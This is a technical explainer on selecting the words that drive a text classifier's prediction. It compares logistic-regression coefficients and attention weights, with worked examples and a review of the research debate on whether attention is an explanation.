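# Selecting the Words That Drive a Text Classifier's Prediction: Logistic-Regression Coefficients, Attention Weights and LIME Compared

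## The task: picking a few words that explain a classifier's decision

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam for an email, or positive or negative for a restaurant review. People who build or use one often want to know why a particular text got its label. The usual explanation is a few words from the text, either listed or highlighted. Three common ways of choosing those words are the coefficients of a logistic regression, the attention weights of a neural network, and LIME, a procedure that deletes words from the text and records how the output changes. These methods can give quite different words for the same text, so readers need to know what each method's selection means.

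### From tokens to a probability

Before a classifier can do anything with a text, a program cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and turns them into numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, set out the simplest case, logistic regression. Each feature of the text, for instance how often a certain word occurs, is a number xᵢ, and training has fixed a weight wᵢ to go with it. The classifier multiplies every feature by its weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, the bias:

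z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The classifier uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to convert the score z, which can be any real number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The classifier labels the text positive if the probability is above 0.5 and negative otherwise. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, a film review scores 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 for positive and 0.30 for negative.

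Neural classifiers compute their own features from the tokens, usually taking word order into account, so "good" after "not" can affect the score differently from "good" on its own. The last step is often a sigmoid, as in logistic regression. Explaining a prediction means working backwards from the classifier's output to the tokens.

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) describes this kind of explanation as a function that takes a model and a text of n tokens and returns n scores, one per token, with higher scores meaning greater importance. The k highest-scoring tokens then form the explanation. People tend to read "importance" causally, expecting a change to a high-scoring token to alter the output more than a change to a low-scoring one, but many methods don't measure importance in such a strict sense.

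The number of words to pick, k, depends on the reader. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, limits the number of words because nobody can make sense of a prediction spread over hundreds of features, even when every weight is shown. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) looks at up to ten words for restaurant and hotel reviews and up to five for single sentences.

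The name "seed" for one of these k tokens comes from *Detecting and Explaining Crisis* (Kshirsagar, Morris and Bowman, 2017), which built a readable phrase from such tokens. An explanation seed is unrelated to the random seed of a training run, the number that fixes the run's random choices.

### A sentence to practise on

In an invented example, a sentiment classifier labels the ten-token review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude" as negative. The task is to pick the three tokens that most influenced this prediction.

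Most people would probably pick "not", "good" and "rude". "Rude" is a safe choice. The other two are harder to judge because they affect the meaning together. "Good" alone is evidence for a positive label, but "not" alone is evidence for very little, since it turns "good" into a complaint and "bad" into faint praise.

No single number for "not" can capture this. Suppose a classifier gives each word a fixed number, adds the numbers up, and has to label "good" and "not bad" as positive and "bad" and "not good" as negative. The number for "not" would have to be below zero to lower the score of "good" and above zero to raise the score of "bad", so the classifier will get at least one of the four fragments wrong. A neural network can get all four right, but then a list with one score per word is a poor description of how it did so.

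Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, found this problem with a neural sentiment classifier. LIME gave "not" a positive influence in a sentence containing "not bad", which would mislead a reader who applied it to a sentence containing "not good". Instead of separate scores, they reported a rule that the classifier predicts positive for at least 95% of similar sentences containing both "not" and "bad". *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows that the problem persists in large language models that judge sentiment, with several methods marking isolated words in a negative review and missing the phrase that accounts for the label.

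"Good" also raises the problem of direction. If the classifier counts it as evidence for a positive label, then it worked against the negative prediction, and it is unclear whether it belongs in the top three. Lai and colleagues rank words by the absolute size of their scores, so "good" could be included. *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) separates words that support the predicted label from words that contradict it, so "good" could top the second list and be missing from the first. Both approaches are reasonable, but a reader who sees "good" highlighted in a negative review needs to know which one was used.

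So the guess "not, good, rude" is a sensible reading of the English. But we can't tell from the sentence alone whether it also describes the classifier correctly, because that depends on which classifier it is.

### Four distinctions

Lai and colleagues use "model" for the trained classifier and "method" for the procedure that scores the tokens. A logistic regression is a model, LIME applied to it is a method, and either can be changed without changing the other. For one review of a burrito restaurant, they list the ten most important words for a support vector machine (a linear classifier, like logistic regression), once from its coefficients and once from LIME. Only five words appear on both lists. Words such as "sauce" and "seating" are only on the coefficient list, while LIME adds words such as "the" and "and". For another model, built from many decision trees, the two methods share nine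 words out of ten. The words given as the explanation for a prediction therefore depend on both the model and the method, and a report of them needs to name both.

A word's importance score can be built into the model or computed post hoc. The coefficient of "rude" is a built-in score. Deleting "rude", running the classifier again and measuring the change in probability gives a post-hoc score. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) calls built-in scores self-explaining and counts attention weights among them, because the model produces them while making the prediction. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) advise against trusting built-in scores more for that reason. They argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs the same testing as any post-hoc method.

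A score can also be local, explaining the prediction for one text, or global, describing the model's behavior across the whole data set. "Awful" may have the most negative coefficient in the vocabulary, but it explains nothing about the invented review, where it does not occur. Lai and colleagues point out that even a linear model's coefficients yield a local explanation if one keeps only the words present in a given text. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) also mentions explanations between the two, which cover a group of predictions, such as all the false positives of one class.

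An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be faithful without being plausible. If most training reviews that mention a waiter are complaints, for example, the classifier may learn to rely heavily on "waiter". For a review that complains about a rude waiter, "waiter" would then be a faithful choice, but readers would probably find "rude" more convincing, even if it mattered less to the prediction.

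Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical explanation system to show how an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions with the system than without it, even though the highlights have no connection to how the classifier reached its answer. So neither user performance nor human approval can establish faithfulness. Agreement with human rationales, the words that annotators mark as the reason for a label, can't establish it either, but is evidence of plausibility.

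They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a long enough search will always find a text on which it misleads. A method needs only to be faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of text to be useful there. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this view for a quite different type of explanation.

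### Who wants the words

Whether faithfulness or plausibility matters more depends on how the explanation is used. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues this for explanations that language models write themselves, and it also holds for lists of words.

A developer hunting for errors needs word lists that faithfully reflect the classifier's decisions. Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME paper has the standard example, a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test messages. LIME's list for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy figure did not reveal that the classifier would fail on text without such headers. A method tuned to produce sensible-looking words would have hidden the fault,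 because it was the irrelevant words in the list that exposed it.

A person working through a long queue of messages, by contrast, still reads each one and makes the decision, and mostly needs to know where to look first. Kshirsagar and colleagues had in mind human responders, who could sift messages faster with the relevant parts highlighted.

There is decent evidence that pointers of this kind save time, though the amounts vary. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) asked 25 professional moderators at Snapchat to judge 2,400 posts each. When the harmful spans were marked and tagged, moderators took 1.34 seconds (7.4%) less per post, with no measurable loss of accuracy. A general statement of the rule the post had supposedly broken saved no time. However, the spans came from human annotators, and most of the spans were correct. They also had tags for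 the role each span played, which a bare list of top words lacks. In *HoT* (2025), people checking language models' answers decided about 15 seconds sooner when the answers had highlights.

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers classify research abstracts and product reviews with highlights of varying quality. Highlighting reduced the effort of classifying but did not make the workers more accurate, and poor highlights could make them less accurate. Highlights meant as a quick guide can therefore be incomplete, but they do harm if they direct the reader to the wrong part of the text.

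Readers' own habits also affect how they interpret explanations. Schuff and colleagues coloured the words of 150 review sentences at random and asked 50 crowdworkers how important particular words had been to the model. Although the colours showed the answer, irrelevant features such as word length shifted the ratings. Short words were rated as less important, so readers may underrate a word like "not". Using bar charts instead of colours removed the effect of word length.

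For some tasks, a few words may be the wrong format for an explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people two explanations of why a classifier had called a review genuine or fake, one with highlighted words and one with written reasons. On a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written reasons much better), understandability averaged 1.31. A few participants liked the highlights for their speed, but many could not tell why those words mattered. Naveed and colleagues attributed this largely to the task, because fake and genuine reviews use much the same vocabulary. Highlights suit sentiment classification better, since a word like "rude" largely indicates the sentiment by itself.

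Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, add regulators, businesses and scientists to developers and responders as groups with an interest in explanations. They expect a physician to want an explanation for one patient and a scientist to want a general pattern. Their survey of about 2,000 papers also found that people outside language-technology research seldom look at a model's internal parts and often use LIME, probably because the software is easy to use. But ease of use is weak evidence that a method's explanations are faithful, and a convincing explanation that misstates what the model did would be especially harmful in Jacovi and Goldberg's example of a judge weighing a prediction about reoffending.

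### The steps in order

1. Choose the model whose prediction needs explaining. This also limits the methods, since only some models have coefficients or attention weights to read.
2. Rank the tokens with a method, and keep the top k.
3. Filter the list, if at all. Dropping function words (articles, pronouns, auxiliaries, negations and the like) clears away "the" and "was", but it takes "not" along with them.
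4. Build a phrase around the tokens that remain, so that a reader gets "not good" or "the waiter was rude" where the list had loose words, and compare it with what human annotators marked.
5. Compare the rankings that other methods and other models give for the same text. Agreement between two rankings is a measure of similarity, and both can be wrong.
6. Test the selected words by removing or replacing them and checking whether the prediction moves.

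## Selecting words by logistic-regression coefficients

A trained logistic regression has one coefficient for every word in its vocabulary, so selecting the words behind a prediction only requires looking up their coefficients and sorting them. The main argument for using the coefficients as an explanation is that the model adds them up to make the prediction.

### The rule and a worked example

If p is the probability of a label, the odds are p/(1 − p). The score z of a logistic regression, which is the bias plus the sum of the weighted features, is the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds:

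z = ln(p / (1 − p))

A positive weight is evidence for the label and a negative weight is evidence against it. The bias, or intercept, is the score of a text that contains none of the words in the vocabulary.

In the simplest version, xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the text and 0 otherwise, so absent words add nothing to the sum. Kshirsagar and colleagues call the words that occur "activated" features and select the k activated words with the highest weights.

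Suppose a model has an intercept of −0.5 and the following weights towards the label "negative" for the words in the invented review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude".

| Word | Weight | Log-odds without it | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 2.1 | −0.7 | 0.33 |
| not | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| waiter | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| was | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.77 |
| food | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.79 |
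| the | 0 | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| and | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| good | −1.6 | 3.0 | 0.95 |

The weights add up to 1.9. With the intercept, the log-odds are 1.4 and the probability of "negative" is 0.80. For k = 3, the rule selects "rude", "not" and "waiter".

Deleting a word changes the log-odds by exactly its weight, but the effect on the probability depends on the rest of the text. Deleting "rude" from this review lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.33. In a review with log-odds of 6, the same deletion would lower it only from 0.998 to 0.980.

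The intercept belongs to no word, so a list of words omits it. The tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, a Python tool for displaying explanations, shows it in a separate row. In one example, a linear classifier predicts whether a message belongs in a medical newsgroup. The text contributes +0.943 and the intercept −0.980, so the intercept slightly outweighs the text's total contribution.

### Signed or absolute weights

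The top three words by absolute coefficient size are "rude", "good" and "not". Kshirsagar and colleagues' description fits either ranking, since they refer to the "most highly-weighted" words in one place and the coefficients' "magnitudes" in another. For a linear classifier, the explanation algorithm in *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) leaves out every word with a negative coefficient.

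A signed ranking suits a reader who wants the reasons for the label, but its order has to depend on the predicted label. If the model had called the review positive, the list should start from the other end, with "good". An absolute ranking better shows how close the decision was. The signed top three add up to 3.3, which would mean a probability of 0.96. This is too high because the list leaves out the evidence against the label. The absolute top three add up to 1.4, the true log-odds, but only because the remaining terms in this example happen to cancel. An absolute list should also show the signs.

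### Weight alone, or weight times value

With presence features, a word's weight equals its contribution to the score, but the two can differ when the features are counts. "Was" occurs twice, so with counts and the same weights it would contribute 0.4 and push "waiter" out of the signed top three. Ranking words by weight times value is better because the model adds up these products. LIME also returns roughly this product for a linear model, up to a constant, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020).

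*Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) splits a word's contribution equally among its occurrences, so each "was" gets 0.2. This works only for plain counts, because if the model uses the logarithm of the count, a second occurrence adds less than the first.

For sentiment, presence may be the better choice anyway. In *Thumbs up?*, Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002) compared counts with presence on 1,400 film reviews. Switching from counts to presence raised the accuracy of a support vector machine from 72.8% to 82.9%, and that of naive Bayes, a simpler probabilistic classifier, from 78.7% to 81.0%. They did not try counts with logistic regression.

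Many classifiers use TF-IDF values, which give more weight to words that few documents contain. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, an audit of a popular fake-news data set, multiplies 1 + ln(count) by

idf = ln((1 + N) / (1 + df)) + 1

where N is the number of training documents and df the number that contain the word. Suppose 700 of 1,000 training reviews contain "not" and 30 contain "waiter". The idf is then 1.36 for "not" and 4.47 for "waiter". If the weights stay the same, "waiter" (0.3 × 4.47 = 1.34) overtakes "not" (0.9 × 1.36 = 1.22).

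A final step usually divides all the values in a text by the square root of the sum of their squares. *A Sea of Words* (2022) notes that this is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. Dividing this way leaves the ranking within a text unchanged but makes each word's value depend on the other words. Deleting "rude" then increases the values of the remaining words, so the log-odds no longer change by exactly the contribution of "rude".

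### Single words or word pairs

Adding features for word pairs lets the classifier get "good", "bad", "not good" and "not bad" all correct, which no single weight for "not" could do. For example, the weights towards "negative" could be −1 for "good", +1 for "bad", 0 for "not", +2 for the pair "not good" and −2 for the pair "not bad". The four fragments then score −1, +1, +1 and −1, all on the correct side of zero. The explanation can also show "not good" as a unit, although "good" may then appear twice, alone and in the pair, with opposite signs.

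The effect of word pairs on accuracy varies. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, adding 16,165 pairs to as many single words raised the accuracy of logistic regression (also called maximum entropy) only from 80.4% to 80.8%. *A Comparison of Techniques for Sentiment Classification of Film Reviews* (2019) reports a rise from 77.21% to 84.22%, and Wang and Manning (2012), in *Baselines and bigrams*, found consistent gains on sentiment tasks. On Verma's news articles, pairs raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, only from 0.9801 to 0.9814. Even when pairs barely improve accuracy, they may be worth including because they are easier to read.

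Word pairs still miss "not very good". To handle such cases, Pang and colleagues added the tag "NOT_" to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, but this made almost no difference to accuracy. Tagging could also spoil an explanation. The invented review has no punctuation, so "rude" would become "NOT_rude".

### Correlated words and the choice of penalty

Training usually includes a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data. An L2 penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights, and an L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. Jurafsky and Martin explain that L2 favours many small weights, whereas L1 sets many weights to zero and leaves a few larger ones. L1 therefore leaves fewer words to explain, but a short text may then contain fewer than k words with nonzero weights.

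The penalty also affects how correlated words share weight. Suppose "customer" and "service" always occur together and have a combined weight of 1.0. Under L2, the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and 1 if one word gets all the weight, so training splits the weight evenly. Each word then ranks below "not" at 0.9, although together they contribute more. Under L1, the penalty is the same for every split between two positive weights, so it doesn't favor either word.

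scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* demonstrates the problem with wage data, in which age and work experience rise together. The guide refits a model on 25 overlapping subsets of the data. With almost no penalty, the coefficient for age was negative whenever that for experience was positive, and vice versa. A stronger L2 penalty made both coefficients smaller and more stable. An L1 penalty suppressed one of the two, and the coefficients varied considerably between subsets. For text, the corresponding warning sign is a word list that changes after retraining on slightly different data, even though the predictions are about as good as before.

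Words that overlap in this way can also substitute for each other. When Verma removed the 1,000 highest-weighted words from the vocabulary, F1 fell only from 0.9814 to 0.9263. The original classifier may well have relied on those words, but a classifier without them could perform nearly as well. So a word's absence from the top of the list is poor evidence that it is uninformative.

Correlation between words can even give weight to a word that is unrelated to the label. Pang and colleagues note that "love" is praise in "I love this movie" but neutral in "This is a love story". Imagine reviews in which "love" occurs only in these two uses, "story" occurs only after "love", and love stories are no better or worse than other films. A model can then measure praise by subtracting the count of "story" from the count of "love". It gives the two words equal and opposite weights, although "story"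 alone is no evidence of a good or bad review.

Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) works through the same subtraction in abstract form. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that these cases refute the common belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That seems too strong for explanations of a single prediction. The model does use "story", so the word is a faithful choice, but it would be wrong to conclude that "story" is typical of bad reviews. Haufe and colleagues proposed a measure in 2014 for finding which words go with a label, described in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023). It replaces each coefficient with the covariance between the feature and the model's output,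 which is zero for "story" in this example.

### Rare words

Jurafsky and Martin warn that a word found in only one class can get a very high weight by accident. If "tepid" occurs in two training reviews, both negative, increasing its weight always fits those reviews slightly better, so only the penalty stops the weight from growing. The rank of "tepid" in a new review then depends on those two reviews and the strength of the penalty. High-ranking words with very low training counts are a sign of this problem.

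A minimum count removes the worst cases, and Verma drops any term found in fewer than five documents. *Filter Drug-induced Liver Injury Literature with Natural Language Processing and Ensemble Learning* (2022) resamples the training data 1,000 times, averages each word's coefficient over the resulting models and ranks the words by these averages. This brings sensible words such as "liver" and "hepatotoxic" to the top. But an average can hide instability, since a coefficient that alternates between 0 and 1 has the same mean as one that stays at 0.5. The averaged ranking also does not describe the particular model that made a prediction.

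### One weight for every text, in any order

The model gives "love" the same weight in praise and in plot summaries, so better estimates of the weights would not help with this word. Pang and colleagues also describe film reviews that list everything that should have made the film good and then condemn it. In such a review, many of the words with large weights point to the wrong label.

Word order has no effect on a model that uses only single words. "The food was good and the waiter was not rude" has the same ten tokens as the invented review, so the model gives this positive sentence the same 0.80 probability of being negative, and the method selects the same three words. Shuffling a text and scoring it again reveals the problem. Word pairs would distinguish these two sentences, but the eli5 tutorial cautions that they only partly solve the problem, because a pair counts the same wherever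 it appears in a text.

### An exact account of one model

These are mostly failures of the model, and the coefficients reflect them correctly. If the model treats "not" and "good" as unrelated, a faithful explanation should show that. Verma chose linear classifiers for the audit for this reason. The highest-weighted words for real news included "said" and the names of weekdays, while those for fake news included "video" and "getty", from image credits. The coefficients made it easy to see that the classifier had learned the house styles of different publishers.

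However, the coefficients explain the model exactly only when all of them are listed, and a shorter list may not help people much in predicting its output. In the user study in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), people who saw a logistic regression's coefficients were no better at predicting its output than people who did not. The coefficients did help people edit texts to lower the model's confidence.

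More seriously, the coefficients describe only the logistic regression. Roszczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing Models for Robust Document Categorization*, say that logistic regression remains a common baseline in industry, where transparency and low computing costs matter. When it is the classifier in use, its coefficients are the natural way to select the words behind a prediction. But the classifier in use is often a more accurate neural network, as in crisis detection, where Kshirsagar and colleagues' best network clearly outperformed their logistic regression. It would be a mistake to explain the network's predictions with the logistic regression's coefficients, even when both models give the same label.

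Verma's results show how much two models trained on the same documents can differ. DistilBERT, a small neural language model, scored an F1 of 0.9993 on ordinary test articles, against 0.9905 for the best linear classifier. On articles about new topics, average precision, which measures how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones, fell by 12.9 points for DistilBERT and 5.2 for the linear classifier. Logistic regression, with the same features as that linear classifier, lost 9.7 points, so even two linear models can rely on the same words to different degrees.

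*Explain, Edit, and Understand* tries to bridge this gap by training a linear "student" on the predictions of BERT, a larger neural language model, instead of on the true labels. The student's coefficients describe BERT only to the extent that the student imitates it well. They did not help people predict BERT's output either, though a list of the student's highest-weighted words helped people lower BERT's confidence.

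## Selecting words by attention weights

Many neural classifiers compute an attention weight for each token as they classify a text, then use these weights to average the token vectors. Selecting the k tokens with the largest weights therefore takes almost no extra computation. Unlike the coefficients of a separate logistic regression, the weights come from the network that made the prediction. Since 2019, however, researchers have disagreed about whether the weights show which words the network relied on.

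### From hidden states to a label

A recurrent network processes a text one token at a time. At each token, it combines the token's embedding (a list of numbers that represents the word) with a summary of the tokens processed so far to produce a hidden state. The crisis-detection network of Kshirsagar and colleagues processes each post once from left to right and once from right to left, then joins each token's two hidden states into one vector, hₜ. The vector for "good" in "the food was not good" can therefore reflect the "not" before it.

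To predict a label, the network has to reduce all these vectors to one. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, did this with a weighted average. For a classifier with two labels, the steps are:

1. Transform each hidden state: uₜ = tanh(W hₜ + b). The function tanh keeps every entry of uₜ between −1 and 1.
2. Compute a score: eₜ = uₜ · c, where c is a context vector, the same for every text.
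3. Turn the scores into weights with the softmax function: αₜ = exp(eₜ) / Σₛ exp(eₛ). The weights are positive and add up to 1.
4. Average the hidden states: d = Σₜ αₜ hₜ.
5. Predict the label: p = σ(w · d + b′).

Training sets c along with the other parameters. Yang and colleagues compare c to a fixed query asking which word is informative.

Suppose a network computes these scores for the invented review "the food was not good and the waiter was rude".

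| Token | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| rude | 3.0 | 20.1 | 0.49 |
| good | 2.0 | 7.4 | 0.18 |
| not | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| waiter | 1.0 | 2.7 | 0.07 |
| each of the other six | 0 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

For k = 3, the method selects "rude", "good" and "not". Because the weights in each text sum to 1, they are hard to compare between texts. A weight of 0.1 is average in a ten-token review and very high in a 200-token review.

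Unlike logistic-regression coefficients, attention weights can vary with context. In the restaurant reviews that Yang and colleagues studied, "good" mostly had low weights in one-star reviews and higher weights as the rating rose, while "bad" showed the opposite trend. If every entry of c is zero, all tokens get the same weight. Compared with this equal-weight network, attention raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points on six data sets.

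### The context vector missing from the crisis paper

Kshirsagar and colleagues say that they use this mechanism, but their printed equations leave out the context vector and apply the softmax directly to uₜ. For each word to get a single weight, uₜ must then be a single number between −1 and 1. The most uneven distribution possible has one token at 1 and all the others at −1. In a text of n tokens, the top token's weight is then

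e / (e + (n − 1)e⁻¹) = e² / (e² + n − 1)

The largest weight one token can get is 0.45 in a text of ten tokens and 0.16 in a text of 40. A token can get more than half of the total only if the text has at most eight tokens. Yet the paper reports that attention initially put most of the weight on a single token, in posts that averaged about three sentences.

The trained network therefore probably did include a context vector c. A score can then be as large as the sum of the absolute values of c's entries, which has no fixed limit. Anyone who rebuilds the network from the printed equations will get much flatter weights than the paper describes.

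### Peaked weights and the penalty against them

The entropy of the attention weights, −Σ αₜ ln αₜ, is 0 when one token has all the weight and reaches its maximum, ln n, when all n tokens have equal weights. Low entropy is a problem when selecting several words. If "rude" has a weight of 0.97 in a ten-token text, the other nine tokens share 0.03, and differences of a few thousandths determine which of them rank second and third.

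Kshirsagar and colleagues responded by adding an L2 penalty on the attention weights to the training objective. They do not give its formula, but it would normally be λ Σ αₜ², which favors an even spread, as it does for coefficients. The sum of squares reaches its maximum of 1 when one token has all the weight, and is 0.30 for the weights in the table above. After this change, the heat map for one post had its highest weights on "i cut myself", but another still had nearly all its weight on "suicide".

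The penalty acts during training, so the network uses the flatter weights in its average. Flattening the weights after training would change only the reported values, not the weights the network uses or which k words rank highest.

The researchers set the strength of the penalty, λ, to 0.0001 by human evaluation, although they did not tune it further to improve their explanation scores. People's judgment of the weights therefore helped decide which network the researchers kept. They describe the heat maps as a reassuring sign that the network uses reasonable features, but sensible-looking weights are weaker evidence of this if the researchers chose the penalty partly to produce them. Showing that the weights are faithful still requires a test that does not depend on human approval.

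With such a small λ, the penalty could add at most 0.0001 to the training loss if it was applied to each text separately. By comparison, a correct prediction with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.105. Even if the software added up the penalties over a batch of 256 texts, the total could not exceed 0.026. If such a small penalty was enough to spread out the attention weights, the network's predictions probably did not depend much on how the weight was distributed among the words.

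In this study, the network with attention also reached a lower F1 on crisis posts (0.76) than a simpler recurrent network (0.80), which has no attention weights for selecting words.

### Why a large weight can have little influence

The prediction depends on the weights only through the average d. Putting step 4 into step 5 gives the log-odds:

z = b′ + Σₜ αₜ (w · hₜ)

Each position contributes its attention weight multiplied by w · hₜ, which measures how strongly its hidden state points towards the label. Suppose one token has an attention weight of 0.7 and a w · hₜ of 0.1, while another has an attention weight of 0.3 and a w · hₜ of 2.0. Their contributions are 0.07 and 0.60. The first token gets 70% of the attention but supplies only about 10% of the total, so ranking by attention puts the two in the wrong order.

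Ranking words by attention alone is like ranking the words in a logistic regression by how often they occur and ignoring their coefficients. Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't show whether a highlighted word such as "good" counted for or against the label.

Multiplying each attention weight by w · hₜ fixes both problems in a network of this kind, and the products plus the bias equal the log-odds. But each product measures the contribution of a position, which may not be the contribution of the word there. If the hidden state at "good" also encodes the "not" before it, a large contribution at that position may come from "not good", but the list will show only "good".

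### The debate of 2019 and 2020

Before 2019, many papers presented attention weights as explanations without testing them. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that faithful weights should rank words much as other measures of importance do, and that very different weights should lead to a different prediction. Their main experiments used bidirectional LSTMs, recurrent networks that process the text in both directions.

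For the first condition, Jain and Wallace compared attention with the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly, and with the change in the output after deleting a word. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 with gradients and about 0.30 with deletion. On newsgroup messages about hockey or baseball, it was only 0.08 to 0.13 with gradients, depending on the class.

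When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, τ with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both data sets. Part of this rise comes from the method, because they held the attention weights fixed while computing gradients, which makes the gradient for a separately processed word proportional to its attention weight. However, agreement with deletion, which does not have this problem, also rose by about 0.375 on average. The results support their suspicion that the main problem is hidden states that mix information from many words.

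To test the second condition, they randomly shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times without changing the hidden states. In one negative film review, "waste" stood out in the original weights, and the network's output was 0.01, close to the minimum. Shuffling changed this output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its original value. For this review, they found weights that emphasized "was" and left the output at 0.01. If both sets of weights fit the prediction equally well, neither shows that the word it emphasizes was responsible for the prediction.

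One exception was the task of recognizing diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where shuffling the attention weights of positive cases changed the output a lot, probably because a few words almost settle the diagnosis. Crisis posts may be similar, since a word such as "suicide" is strong evidence by itself, but Kshirsagar and colleagues did not run the shuffling test. Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that the many irrelevant words in a text may lower τ, and that attention might agree better with other measures on the top k words alone, which are the only words that count here.

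Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the easier question of whether the weights show how much the inputs to the attention layer itself matter. They set individual weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1 and reran only the final classification layer. Removing the item with the highest weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one. But the difference was often close to zero, even when the two weights differed by 0.4, and in more than 80% of texts neither removal changed the label.

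Serrano and Smith ranked items by attention weight and removed them from the top down until the label changed, since a good ranking should need few removals. They also ranked items by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 networks whose encoders mix in context, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking for more than half of the texts. They concluded that attention is a noisy indicator of importance.

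Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the weak correlations convincing but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had adjusted each text's weights separately without requiring that any trained network could produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation need not be the only one possible.

They proposed four tests. The first replaces learned attention with equal weights. On two news data sets, this barely lowered F1 (from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other). They dropped both data sets, because weights that a classifier does not need cannot explain much. The second test retrains the network from different random starting points to see how much attention varies from that change alone. The weights were quite stable for short film-review sentences but varied a lot for patients without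 diabetes.

For the third test, they trained a simple network that sees each word without its neighbors and averages the results using weights supplied from outside. If an LSTM's attention weights pick out informative words, they should help this network too. For the fourth test, they trained a complete second LSTM, the adversary, to make the same predictions as the first with attention weights as different as possible. The table gives F1 scores for the four remaining data sets. The last three columns show the simple network's scores with different supplied weights.

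| Data set | LSTM, learned attention | LSTM, equal weights | Simple network, equal weights | Simple network, LSTM's weights | Simple network, adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

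The LSTM's weights improved the simple network on every data set and worked better than weights the simple network learned itself. The adversary's weights worked much worse, except on the anemia data. Learned attention therefore contains information about which words matter for the task. Even so, an adversary on film reviews reached an F1 of 0.906 with clearly different attention weights, although the alternative weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace.

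The third test shows that attention tends to favor words that are informative about the label, but not that the LSTM used those words for a particular prediction. Finding two networks with different attention weights is also not strong evidence against attention, since each set of weights could accurately describe its own network, just as two logistic regressions can divide weight differently between correlated words.

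Shuffling the weights inside one network gives stronger evidence against attention as an explanation. If the output stays the same wherever the weight goes, the position of the weight cannot explain the output, even though the network would never produce the shuffled weights by itself. Anyone planning to use attention can run this test on their own classifier by repeating only the last step of the computation.

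The goal of most papers in the debate was to tell a developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why anyone with this goal should use attention, since researchers had designed other methods for it. One is gradient × input, which multiplies the gradient for a word's embedding by the embedding itself. Such methods follow the whole computation from the words to the output, whereas attention covers one step in the middle. They also take little compute, since most need only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

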